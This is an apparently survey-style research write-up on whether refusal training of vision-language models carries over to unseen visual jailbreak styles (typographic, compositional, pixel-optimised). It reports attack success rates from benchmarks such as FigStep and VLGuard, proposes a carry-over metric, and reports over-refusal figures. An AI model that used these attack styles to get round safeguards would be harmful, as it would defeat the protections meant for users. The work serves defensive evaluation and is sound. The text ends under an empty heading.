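# Does refusal training of vision-language models carry over to visual jailbreak styles they never saw?

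## How are vision-language models taught to refuse, and what kinds of image get round it?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can attach a photograph or screenshot and get a written answer to a question about it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence, much as they train text-only chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that draws out a harmful answer despite this training. Images give attackers more ways to do this because the harmful part of a request can be in the image instead of the typed text.

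One remedy is refusal fine-tuning, which trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with harmless requests and normal answers. The training set can include only some kinds of harmful image, and an attacker can use another kind. It is unclear whether the refusals will carry over to that kind, partly because of how images are fed into a language model.

### How an image reaches the language model

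The standard design joins three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write down compactly. A vision encoder $E$ turns the image $x$ into a list of vectors, one for each patch of the picture. A projection layer $P$ maps each of those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model $f$ then receives the projected patches, followed by the words of the request $q$, and processes the whole sequence as if it were text:

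$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ stands for the word vectors of the request, and the semicolon joins the two lists end to end.

The pattern goes back to LLaVA, an open model that safety researchers have used heavily since *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described it. LLaVA connects an existing image encoder to an existing chat model, Vicuna, through a single matrix. The first training stage adjusted only the matrix, using 595,000 captioned images. The second kept the encoder fixed and updated the matrix and the language model together, using 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about pictures. Both stages were meant to teach the model to talk sensibly about images, so any refusals LLaVA had came from Vicuna.

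According to Lee and colleagues, most current vision-language models come from updating an image encoder and a language model together on multimodal data. Others learn from images and text from the start, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls native multimodal pre-training. The controlled experiments on refusal training mostly use open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that join an encoder to an existing language model.

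### Why safety training on text may not cover images

The language model learned its refusals from typed requests. Its abilities can extend to a new kind of input when its safety training does not, which Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) call "mismatched generalization" in *One Modality to Forget Them All*. Image tokens start out as a new kind of input but become more like text tokens in later layers. Lee and colleagues fitted an encoder to GLM-5.2, a text model of 743 billion parameters, and measured the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token. It rose from 0.02 at the input, where the two were almost at right angles, to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77.

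So the two kinds of token do merge, but perhaps too late to help. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that, across models, a larger gap between image and text embeddings correlated with more unsafe answers to harmful prompts. It also reports that the gap appears in pre-training and survives fine-tuning. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) comes closer to identifying a mechanism. It reports that visual signs of danger fell outside the region that the language model uses for unsafe content, and that they faded further from layer to layer. On this account, the language model has the safety knowledge it needs, but the image fails to trigger it.

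Adding vision can also weaken a model's refusals of plain text. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave the same text-only questions to vision-language models and to the language models they were built on. On the harmful questions in XSTest, which also includes harmless questions that sound harmful, Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 9.5% and LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 26.5%. Retraining LLaVA without 247 samples that a classifier had flagged as unsafe lowered its rate only to 22.5%, so those samples explain only part of the increase. LLaVA also answered more of the harmless questions than Vicuna did (91% against 74%), so much of the change looks like a greater willingness to answer questions of any kind.

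Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, found the same direction of effect in three pairs of models, using prompts with images and answers labelled by hand. It is less clear how the damage depends on the fine-tuning method. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, write that it grows with the share of parameters updated. Zong and colleagues instead found more damage from LoRA, which updates fewer parameters because it trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. After LoRA fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 31% of the harmful questions. The difference between methods nearly disappeared on the cleaned data, which suggests that LoRA had learned the bad samples faster.

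The most direct evidence on where refusals come from is a more recent study of newer models, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested ten models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, combining each of eight image conditions with three kinds of typed request. When the typed request was openly harmful, half of the models refused more than 90% of the time in every image condition, including no image. When the typed request neutrally asked for the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models if the image was a harmful picture. They ranged from 61% to 100% if the image contained the harmful request as written words. Refusal seems to depend on the text that a model manages to read, even when that text arrives through the image encoder.

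Four of the ten models were natively multimodal and showed the same pattern, which is evidence against the idea that the weakness comes only from adding an image encoder to an already trained language model. Li and colleagues chose their 472 harmful intents because models already tended to refuse them as text, so the result provides little evidence about how models handle borderline requests.

### The training example and the loss

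A training example for refusal consists of an image, a request and a target answer. For example, the image might be a photograph of an envelope with a private person's name and address legible on it, the request might ask the model to work out when that person is likely to be away from home, and the target answer might be "I'm sorry, I can't help with tracking a private individual." A well-made dataset may also pair the same photograph with a harmless request, such as describing the stamp, and an ordinary answer. VLGuard, a dataset built by Zong and colleagues, pairs its harmless images with both kinds of request.

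Training then raises the probability of the target answer, one token at a time. If the refusal consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the supervised loss on one example is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the refusal before token $t$. A token to which the model gives probability 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1. The image and the request appear only as conditions. No term in the sum refers to the reason for refusing, so any feature of the input that reliably goes with a refusal can bring the loss down.

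On its own this loss has a trivial solution, which is to refuse everything. Developers therefore add a second term. In the notation of Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, the full problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r), \qquad \gamma \ge 0$$

where $D_u$ holds the unsafe requests with their refusals and $D_r$, the "retain" set, holds harmless material with normal answers. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much a worse answer to a harmless request costs relative to a missed refusal. A small $\gamma$ gives a model that refuses readily and gets less useful. A large one protects ordinary performance and may leave some harmful requests answered.

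In practice, training often counts every example equally, so the ratio of harmless to harmful examples plays the role of $\gamma$. An ablation by Zong and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5-7B shows the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. VLGuard has about one harmless request for every two harmful ones. After training on VLGuard alone, the model refused all the harmful XSTest questions but answered only 42% of the harmless ones, down from 91%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised the ratio to roughly three harmless examples for each harmful one. The model then answered 81% of the harmless questions but failed to refuse 6% of the harmful ones.

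### Before or after the model is finished

The run with 5,000 extra examples used post-hoc fine-tuning, in which a short further round of training adds refusals to a finished model. It took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors. Mixed fine-tuning instead adds the refusals to the original vision-language training data, so the model learns to refuse while it learns to talk about pictures. This requires access to that data, which outsiders often lack. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, fell back on the post-hoc method for two newer models for this reason.

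The ratio of harmless to harmful examples differs greatly between the two runs. In the mixed run on LLaVA-1.5, safety data made up 0.3% of the total, so the ratio was several hundred to one. Yet on XSTest the mixed model scored close to the post-hoc one, answering 82% of the harmless questions and 4% of the harmful ones. The two runs also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean measurement of $\gamma$. Still, if such a small share of safety data is enough, these refusals must be very easy to learn, which raises the question of what the model learns from them.

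Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers instead of single target answers. For each image and question, the dataset holds a chosen answer and a rejected one, as in SPA-VL, a large safety dataset that Chen and colleagues examine. In one common version, direct preference optimisation, the loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Other versions first train a separate model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. The rejected answers show the model what not to write, which plain supervision does not. For unsafe questions, though, the chosen answers in SPA-VL are again refusals, so the model can still learn to rely on features that merely accompany refusal.

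### Five places to put the harm

An attack style is a group of inputs that convey a harmful request in the same way. The simplest way to tell styles apart is by where the harmful meaning appears in the input.

| Attack style | Where the harmful meaning sits | The typed text |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful photograph | In what the picture plainly shows, such as a weapon or an injury | Anything from harmless to openly harmful |
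| Generated image that matches the request | In the request, with a synthetic picture of the same subject beside it | Harmful, or close to it |
| Typographic | In words drawn inside the image | Harmless |
| Compositional | In the combination, since each part looks harmless alone | Harmless |
| Pixel-optimised | In no visible feature of the picture: an algorithm has adjusted the pixel values to make a model comply | Harmful or harmless, depending on the attack |

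A model needs different abilities to refuse each of these styles. It has to recognise an object or a scene to refuse an openly harmful photograph. For a typographic attack, it has to read the text and treat it as a request. Compositional harm requires inference. Ding and colleagues give the example of a picture of a camera and a picture of a bedroom, which are harmless separately but can together imply secret filming.

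Pixel-optimised images are the odd ones out. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, define the altered image as $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $\epsilon$ caps its size. With a small enough $\epsilon$, a person sees nothing unusual. Ye and colleagues point out that text comes in discrete symbols while pixel values vary continuously in a very large space, which makes such changes easier to find and harder to defend against. (Some papers use "compositional" for attacks that pair an optimised image with harmless text. Because the effect comes from the adjusted pixels, those attacks belong in the last row.)

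### Keeping score

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test inputs that get a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge. The rate depends on the choice of judge. Zong and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases, and check the result with a classifier. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Phrase matching takes little compute, but it counts confused answers, irrelevant answers and unusually worded refusals as successful attacks.

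Li and colleagues ran into the second problem. They silenced a small group of neurons, 88 per model on average, that they had linked to refusing harmful text. In some models this mostly removed the stock refusal phrases, so safety would have seemed to collapse under phrase matching, but a stronger language model acting as judge still classed many of the answers as refusals.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as the XSTest question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). It should be reported alongside every attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal can also depend on the image, even a blank one. Zhang and colleagues attached a blank white picture to typed requests that were harmless but sounded sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on these requests rose from 12% to 63%, but stayed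 at 2% on plainly neutral ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly changed, and three open models showed no such effect.

### Two explanations for a low attack success rate

A fine-tuned model that refuses nearly every harmful image in its test set may have learned to recognise harmful intent in any form. Or it may have learned what its training examples looked like, including surface cues, as Chen and colleagues suspect. In either case, we would expect a low value for each term of the training objective and a low attack success rate on new images from the same source.

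Inputs whose appearance doesn't match their harm can help show whether a model recognises harmful intent or has only learned what harmful images look like. A model that recognises intent should refuse a typographic attack it can read, even if its refusal training included only photographs, and should answer a harmless question about an alarming picture. A model that has learned appearances will tend to comply with the attack and refuse the harmless question. Pixel-optimised images are a weaker test, because a model that judges intent well in ordinary pictures could still fail when the altered pixels corrupt what it perceives.

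## What counts as resisting an unseen style, and how can it be tested?

To show that refusal training generalises, researchers often test the model on a benchmark that contributed nothing to its training data. But a new benchmark usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. For example, Zong and colleagues trained models on VLGuard and tested them on FigStep, a set of typographic attacks. FigStep differs from VLGuard in its topics, its wording, the look of its images and where the harmful meaning appears. A good result doesn't show which of these changes the model can handle in isolation.

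### Five kinds of change

Take the earlier example of a photographed envelope and a request to work out when the addressee is likely to be away from home. Suppose a model has learned to refuse it. An attacker, or a tester, could then change any of five things:

- **The harm topic.** The photograph shows a bank card and the request is about fraud.
- **The wording.** The request is the same, but it now comes as a line in a short story.
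- **The visual form.** The envelope appears as a pencil sketch or a poor scan.
- **The place of the harmful meaning.** The request moves from the typed text into the picture, or the harm arises only when the model combines two harmless parts.
- **The target of the attack.** The attacker has a copy of the fine-tuned model and runs an algorithm to find pixel values that make this particular model comply.

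A new topic tests how broad the model's notion of harm is, while a new visual form mostly tests perception. Moving the harmful meaning tests whether the model can connect what it sees with what the user wants. An attack computed against the model tests it on the worst input the attacker can find, and good behaviour on typical inputs is little evidence of how the model will handle that one.

The attacker's access matters as well as the attack style, and Jain and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension. In Ye and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. Images computed on the original model are a weak test of the fine-tuned one. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that safety-tuned models could resist most such images and still fail against a stronger attack.

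### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs

Existing benchmarks mostly distinguish only between unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause failure. Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, tested the two separately. For unfamiliar inputs, the models answered simple questions about line sketches and about photographs of objects with odd textures or poses. Nearly all the models correctly answered more than 95% of the yes/no questions about the photographs. Adding a counterfactual clause to the question, such as one supposing that someone had removed the object, lowered average accuracy on yes/no questions by about 33 points. The models therefore handled a new visual form much better than new wording.

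*MultiTrust* (2024) shows a similar gap between unfamiliar and adversarial images. Models differed only modestly on unfamiliar inputs, but adversarial images cut most models' accuracy at captioning simple objects from more than 90% to below 20%.

These results are about accuracy, though, and a model can recognise an object in a sketch and still help someone misuse it. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) groups natural and adversarial shifts under "robustness" and harmful answers under "safety". Whether a model still refuses when a request's visual form changes is a question about both. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) separates jailbreak images made with typography or an image generator from those optimised pixel by pixel, which is closer to the distinction needed here.

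### The training-by-test grid

The ideal experiment fine-tunes a separate copy of the same model on each training style, with the same number of refusals and the same harmless examples, and then evaluates every copy on every test style. The results form a grid with training styles as rows and test styles as columns.

The test requests should be the same in every cell, and none of them should appear in training. Otherwise a column with many borderline requests could look like a difficult style. Some of the material already exists. According to *The Safety Reminder* (2025), MM-SafetyBench shows each harmful query as a generated image, as typography and as a mixture of the two. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) delivered the same 200 harmful goals through several channels, including text drawn on an image. Alternating the channel within a conversation did not reliably raise attack success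 in any of 24 comparisons. Some of the apparent differences between styles in other work may therefore come from different requests.

The tester has to recompute the images in a pixel-optimised column for each row's model. Reusing one saved set would only show whether training had stopped those particular images from working.

The grid has a precedent in research on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on five types of image distortion at various strengths and tested them on 32 attacks. Training on strongly warped images generally helped against strong warping but reduced accuracy against every other type of attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that such a trade-off must exist in a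 simple statistical setting. It's an open question whether refusals behave the same way, but a grid should allow for the possibility that training on one style weakens refusal of another.

### Carry-over

Let $A_0(t)$ be the attack success rate on style $t$ before refusal training, and $A_s(t)$ the rate after training on style $s$. Carry-over from $s$ to $t$ is the fall in attack success on $t$ after training on $s$, divided by the fall after training on $t$ itself:

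$$C(s \to t) = \frac{A_0(t) - A_s(t)}{A_0(t) - A_t(t)}$$

A value of 0 means that training on $s$ did not change resistance to $t$, 1 means that it worked as well as training on $t$ directly, and a negative value means that it reduced resistance to $t$. If training on $t$ itself has little effect on that resistance, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means very little.

The attack success rates in this small grid are invented:

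| Training style | Photographs | Typographic | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Photographs | 10% | 40% | 38% |
| Typographic | 45% | 10% | 36% |
| Compositional | 25% | 30% | 20% |

Carry-over from photographs to typographic attacks is $(50-40)/(50-10) = 0.25$. From photographs to compositional attacks it is $(40-38)/(40-20) = 0.10$. After training on photographs, the model's attack success rate is almost the same for both styles (40% and 38%), but the rate for compositional attacks was lower before training (40%, compared with 50% for typographic attacks), so training reduced it less.

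Carry-over can also differ by direction. In this grid, compositional training carries over to photographs at $35/50 = 0.70$, while photograph training carries over to compositional attacks at 0.10. Even with carry-over of 0.70, a quarter of the photograph attacks succeed, so a report of carry-over should include the raw success rates.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, uses a similar measure for classifiers. It divides a classifier's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. This ratio uses the final accuracy instead of the improvement, so a classifier with no adversarial training averaged 14 out of 100 across six unforeseen attacks, whereas its carry-over would be zero. The results also show why the diagonal of the grid can mislead. As training used larger distortions of one type, the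 score on that type rose from 72 to 89, while the average on the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42 to 38.

### Controls

A model that refuses every request would score very well on carry-over to unseen styles. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a study of text-only jailbreaks, reports a model that came close to this. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, Llama-3.1-8B rejected at least 98.7% of attacks from each of six families absent from its training, but it gave helpful answers to only 4.4% of ordinary requests.

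Each harmful input needs a matched harmless input in the same visual form. For a typographic attack, this would be a harmless request drawn in the same lettering and layout. A model that refuses both may just be refusing any picture of text. If the model answers the harmless request sensibly, it can read the lettering, so illegible text is not the reason the attacks fail.

Two more controls remove the image's content. The first uses a blank image to measure how often the mere presence of a picture triggers a refusal. Ding and colleagues found that this happens often in models tuned on VLGuard. The second sends the text prompt alone to check for visual leakage, where the typed words already reveal the harm. *VLSBench* (2024) was built to avoid this flaw. If a model refuses just as often without the image, the test provides little evidence about how the model handles visual input.

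The threshold for success, like the choice of judge, can change the result a great deal. Wang and colleagues reported a strict success rate, which counts only full compliance, and a lenient rate, which also counts partial but usable help. For one multi-turn attack on Gemini 3 Flash, the strict rate was 27% and the lenient rate was 83%. They used a judge separate from the attacking model and the models under test, and checked it against a second classifier and human labels.

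Judges can also score answers to harmless requests incorrectly. In *Think in Safety* (2025), automatic scoring marked some helpful answers as wrong because they also advised caution. One of these answers recommended a heavy-duty drill and told the user to put safety first. The researchers switched to three human annotators.

### The discrimination score

The discrimination score combines results on harmful inputs and their harmless matches:

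$$D = P(\text{refuse or warn} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse or warn} \mid \text{matched harmless})$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything without a warning.

The score is especially useful when each text prompt $q$ appears once with a safe image and once with an unsafe one. A model that ignores the image has the same probability $r(q)$ of refusing or warning in both cases, so each pair contributes $r(q) - r(q) = 0$ to the expected score. The expected score is therefore zero however cautious the model is, although random variation in the answers can move the measured score slightly.

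MSSBench, the benchmark from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), has this design, with 1,960 image-request pairs split evenly between safe and unsafe situations. Ding and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on it before any refusal training, and the model responded appropriately in 2.67% of the unsafe situations and 99.67% of the safe ones. If every error on the safe side was a refusal or warning, the discrimination score is $2.67 - 0.33 = 2.34$ percentage points, so the image barely affected how cautious the model was.

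Not every paired benchmark has this property. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) keeps the scene and changes the user's intent in the conversation, so a model that ignores the image could still score well above zero. The benchmark also has a text-only version of each sample, which helps show how much the words alone reveal.

### Zero successes and repeated tries

An attack success rate of 0% doesn't mean that the attack never works. Suppose that none of 500 independent trials succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

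$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%$$

If no attack succeeds in 50 trials, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 5.8%. FigStep has 500 images, 50 for each of ten topics, so if a model resists all of them, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 0.6%. This bound applies only to more images made from FigStep's fixed template, not to text drawn in another way.

Attackers can also try again. If each try succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in three independent tries is

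$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

Real tries are rarely independent. If the same 5% of requests always work and the others never do, repeating them gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do much better than independent tries would. Wang and colleagues found that single, direct text requests fully succeeded 3.1% of the time on average across six models. At that rate, ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 27% of the time. An automated procedure that rewrote requests over up to ten attempts reached success rates between 46% and 93%, depending on the model. A useful benchmark result should therefore include the number of tries per request and whether the attacker could adapt.

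### Has anyone filled the grid?

I found no study that fills the whole grid for vision-language models. An evaluation that tests one kind of refusal training against several attacks fills only one row. Carry-over can't be calculated from that row alone, because the denominator requires results from models trained on each of those attacks.

Text-only research has come closer. *AttentionSwitch* trained separate versions of five models on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks or one kind of optimised text, then tested each on nine attack families. For DeepSeek-7B, training on plain requests raised the rejection rate on human-written jailbreaks from 43.8% to 93.2%, while training on those jailbreaks raised it to 98.7%. The carry-over was therefore 0.90, and over-refusal did not increase. However, the method adjusts the strength of selected attention heads without changing the model's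 weights, so refusal fine-tuning may behave differently.

The nearest thing for images is a small defence experiment by Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 harmful requests drawn in plain lettering and another on 500 drawn in irregular lettering, adding harmless examples to both. Attack success rates on 50 test items per style were:

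| Training style | Plain lettering | Irregular lettering | Scrambled harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Plain lettering | 2% | 26% | 32% |
| Irregular lettering | 8% | 4% | 30% |

Carry-over is $34/56 \approx 0.61$ from plain to irregular lettering and $40/46 \approx 0.87$ from irregular to plain. These figures are rough because, with 50 items, a measured rate of 26% has a 95% interval of about 16% to 40%. Both training styles put the harm in written words, so comparing them tests only a change in visual form.

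The protection was weaker against scrambled pictures, which are a bigger change. But Zhou and colleagues took those pictures from a different benchmark and caution against comparing the columns directly. They also trained no model on scrambled pictures, so carry-over to that style is undefined.

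## Does training on harmful photographs and memes stop typographic attacks?

A 2024 result suggested that refusals carry over easily from one attack style to another. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, their set of photographs, memes and advertisements, then tested it on FigStep's typographic attacks. The attack success rate fell from 90.4% to 0%, although the training data contained no FigStep images.

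### The dataset and the main result

VLGuard has 2,000 training images, of which 977 are harmful and 1,023 harmless. GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision model, classified each image and wrote the requests and responses. Each harmful image has one request and a refusal, and each harmless image has one harmful and one harmless request, which makes about 3,000 request-response pairs. The refusals cover privacy, risky behaviour, deception and discrimination.

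For post-hoc training, Zong and colleagues added 5,000 ordinary examples from the original training data of the models. They also tested MiniGPT-v2, an open model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The table gives attack success rates on FigStep and on harmful images from VLGuard's own test set:

| Model | VLGuard harmful images | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 72.6% | 90.4% |
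| LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc | 0.2% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixed | 0.9% | 0% |
| MiniGPT-v2, original | 87.3% | 93.6% |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 12.4% | 2% |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 10.2% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B also went from 92.9% to 0 on FigStep. When judged by Llama Guard, a classifier of harmful text, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate also fell from 88.8% before training to 0 afterwards, so phrase matching doesn't explain the zeros.

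Zong and colleagues trained no model on typographic attacks, so the denominator of the carry-over ratio, the drop in attack success that such training would produce, is unknown. But it can't exceed the starting attack success rate. Carry-over to FigStep is therefore at least $90.4/90.4 = 1$ for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and at least $91.6/93.6 \approx 0.98$ for MiniGPT-v2 after post-hoc training. Taken at face value, training on photographs and memes protected these models about as well as training on typographic attacks could have.

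Oddly, though, MiniGPT-v2 resisted FigStep better than it resisted new images from the same sources as its training data. An unfamiliar style would normally be harder. Errors in VLGuard's labels may explain part of this. One of the researchers checked 100 samples by hand and disagreed with GPT-4's safety label on 19, so some of the apparent attack successes may be reasonable answers about harmless images. FigStep may also be easy to refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm.

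### Fewer images and a missing topic

In one of two further experiments that used LLaVA-1.5-7B with post-hoc LoRA training, Zong and colleagues trained on 500 VLGuard images with all the privacy examples removed. The attack success rate on harmful privacy images still fell to zero, though the test set has only 69 such images, so the true rate could be as high as about 4%. This is good evidence that refusals carry over to a new harm topic, but it provides little evidence about a new attack style, because GPT-4V wrote the requests for both the training and the test images, and harm appeared in the same kinds of places in both.

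The other experiment varied the number of VLGuard images from 100 to 2,000. A small number was enough to reduce compliance with plain harmful text requests, but more images kept improving resistance to text requests that also told the model to begin by agreeing. Even after post-hoc training on the full dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 13% of requests with that added instruction, down from 78%. Adding the instruction to text requests left more successful attacks than switching from photographs to FigStep did.

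Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, the model answered only 42% of the harmless XSTest questions. These examples don't need to contain images, since text-only ones worked as well as ones from LLaVA's own training data. Training on VLGuard alone hardly changed the model's scores on two visual question-answering benchmarks (the average went from 61.4 to 61.6), so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the over-refusal.

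### Other models and other pictures of text

*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) also tested typographic attacks. On the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, typography raised attack success by an average of more than 30 percentage points compared with asking the question without an image. Generated pictures alone had a smaller effect.

Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MMJ-Bench*, crossed several defences with several attacks, building all the attacks from the same 200 harmful requests. One of the defences was fine-tuning on VLGuard with 5,000 ordinary examples. The HarmBench classifier gave these attack success rates before and after training:

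| Model | FigStep | Generated pictures with typography |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5% → 0% | 27% → 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.5% → 0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Qwen-VL | 42% → 33% | 27% → 25% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 6% → 1% | 12.5% → 5% |

The LLaVA results agree with the original study and extend it to a different kind of image. For Qwen-VL, however, VLGuard training reduced the attack success rate only slightly on every attack in the benchmark. The reason is unclear because Weng and colleagues did not report how Qwen-VL did on VLGuard's own test images. The refusals may have failed to carry over, or the model may have barely learned them. It trained for one epoch, whereas Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA for three, and its ordinary examples came from the training sets of other models.

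A low attack success rate can mean that a model is too weak to carry out the request, rather than that it has had good safety training. This explains MiniGPT-4's low starting rate. Weng and colleagues found that the model often mistook FigStep for a request to generate an image and apologised that it could not do so. InstructBLIP, another older model, just repeated the text in the picture.

The same problem limits a more recent comparison, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), which counts an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed. Under this stricter rule, VLGuard training reduced LLaVA-1.5's FigStep rate from 15.5% to 0 and its rate for another attack, HIMRD, from 20.2% to 1.2%. Two other attacks, MML and CS-DJ, succeeded less than 1% of the time even before training, so there was almost nothing to reduce. MML's rate rose by about half a point after training,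 but that is too small a change to support a conclusion, especially as the paper's text and table give different figures. Yet MML reached 52% on Qwen3-VL-Plus, and CS-DJ reached 48% on a model from ByteDance. LLaVA-1.5 probably can't follow these two attacks well enough to be a useful test of whether refusals carry over to them.

Typographic attacks still worked on newer models that had not been trained on VLGuard. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, FigStep succeeded 28% to 51% of the time on five open models from 2024 and 2025, and 4% to 24% of the time on five closed ones, including 4% on GPT-5.

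### Was FigStep really unseen?

VLGuard's images come from five existing collections:

| Source | Training images |
|---|---|
| Flickr photographs labelled private or public | 900 |
| Hateful memes | 500 |
| Photographs of objects such as weapons and cigarettes | 300 |
| Clickbait and deceptive advertisements | 200 |
| Political memes | 100 |

800 of the 2,000 images are memes or advertisements, which usually contain text. Some of that text is harmless, but at least some of the examples closely resemble a typographic attack. Zong and colleagues print one example in which the image is an advertisement for a supposed cure for ringing in the ears. The typed request asks the model to follow the medical advice in the image, and the target answer is a refusal. As in FigStep, the harmful content is in the image's text, and the typed request only refers to it.

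VLGuard teaches the model to refuse a harmful image even when the typed request is harmless, so the model had already seen harm moved out of the typed text. It had also seen some of the harm topics. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) took its ten topics from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and Zong and colleagues used OpenAI's policies and Meta's guide to responsible use. Both datasets cover hate speech and financial advice, for example. The largest remaining change was in appearance, from words on a meme or an advertisement to a plain request on an otherwise empty image. Training on VLGuard without the 800 memes and advertisements would have been a cleaner test, but Zong and colleagues did not try it.

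Another problem is that FigStep's images all follow one template and come with the same harmless typed prompt, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing anything in that format. Format can affect refusals, as Zhang and colleagues showed when they changed Claude's refusal rate by attaching a blank picture. Chen and colleagues also found that changing the question words raised FigStep's success rate on VLGuard-tuned LLaVA from 0 to between 20% and 28%, which we wouldn't expect if the model were relying only on the harmful text in the image.

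Zong and colleagues also print a refusal that doesn't match its image. The text in the image is about recruiting terrorists, but the refusal is about trading human organs. They may have paired the wrong image and answer in the appendix. If the pairing is right, the model refused without reading the request correctly.

### Refusals without the harmful pictures

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, trained four LLaVA models on VLGuard's text but replaced its images with random harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. The attack success rate on FigStep was still 0 for three of the models. If VLGuard worked by teaching the model what harmful pictures look like, replacing those pictures should have undone much of the benefit.

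The fourth model, LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 8B, had a rate of 99.8% before training, 0% after training on the real VLGuard and 38.4% after training with the swapped images. The original pictures therefore helped this model, although most of the improvement did not depend on them.

Other parts of the dataset mattered even less. FigStep's success rate was 0 for all four models when the researchers removed all the harmless request-answer pairs from VLGuard, and also when they instead replaced every detailed refusal with the same short sentence. They then took 2,000 conversations about medical images, unrelated to safety, replaced one ordinary answer in each with a refusal, and added 5,000 normal examples. They report that training LLaVA-1.5 on this data made it substantially safer on harmful multimodal requests.

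Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that the model retains its original safety training, but that visual training has taught it to comply with almost any request that comes with an image. On this view, a few thousand refusals are enough to correct this compliance. Pairing those refusals with images may matter, since the text-only safety data that Zong and colleagues tried left FigStep's success rate at 87%.

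This explanation is compatible with real resistance to typographic attacks. Once the model loses its tendency to comply, it might read the harmful text in the image and refuse it as it would a typed request. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that models can do this without VLGuard. When they combined a harmless typed request with an image of harmful text, the ten models they tested refused between 10% and 60% of the time. With harmful pictures in place of the text, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. But training a model to refuse harmless medical questions could also just make it refuse more of everything, and a fall in attack success wouldn't distinguish this from real resistance.

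### Harmless pictures of text

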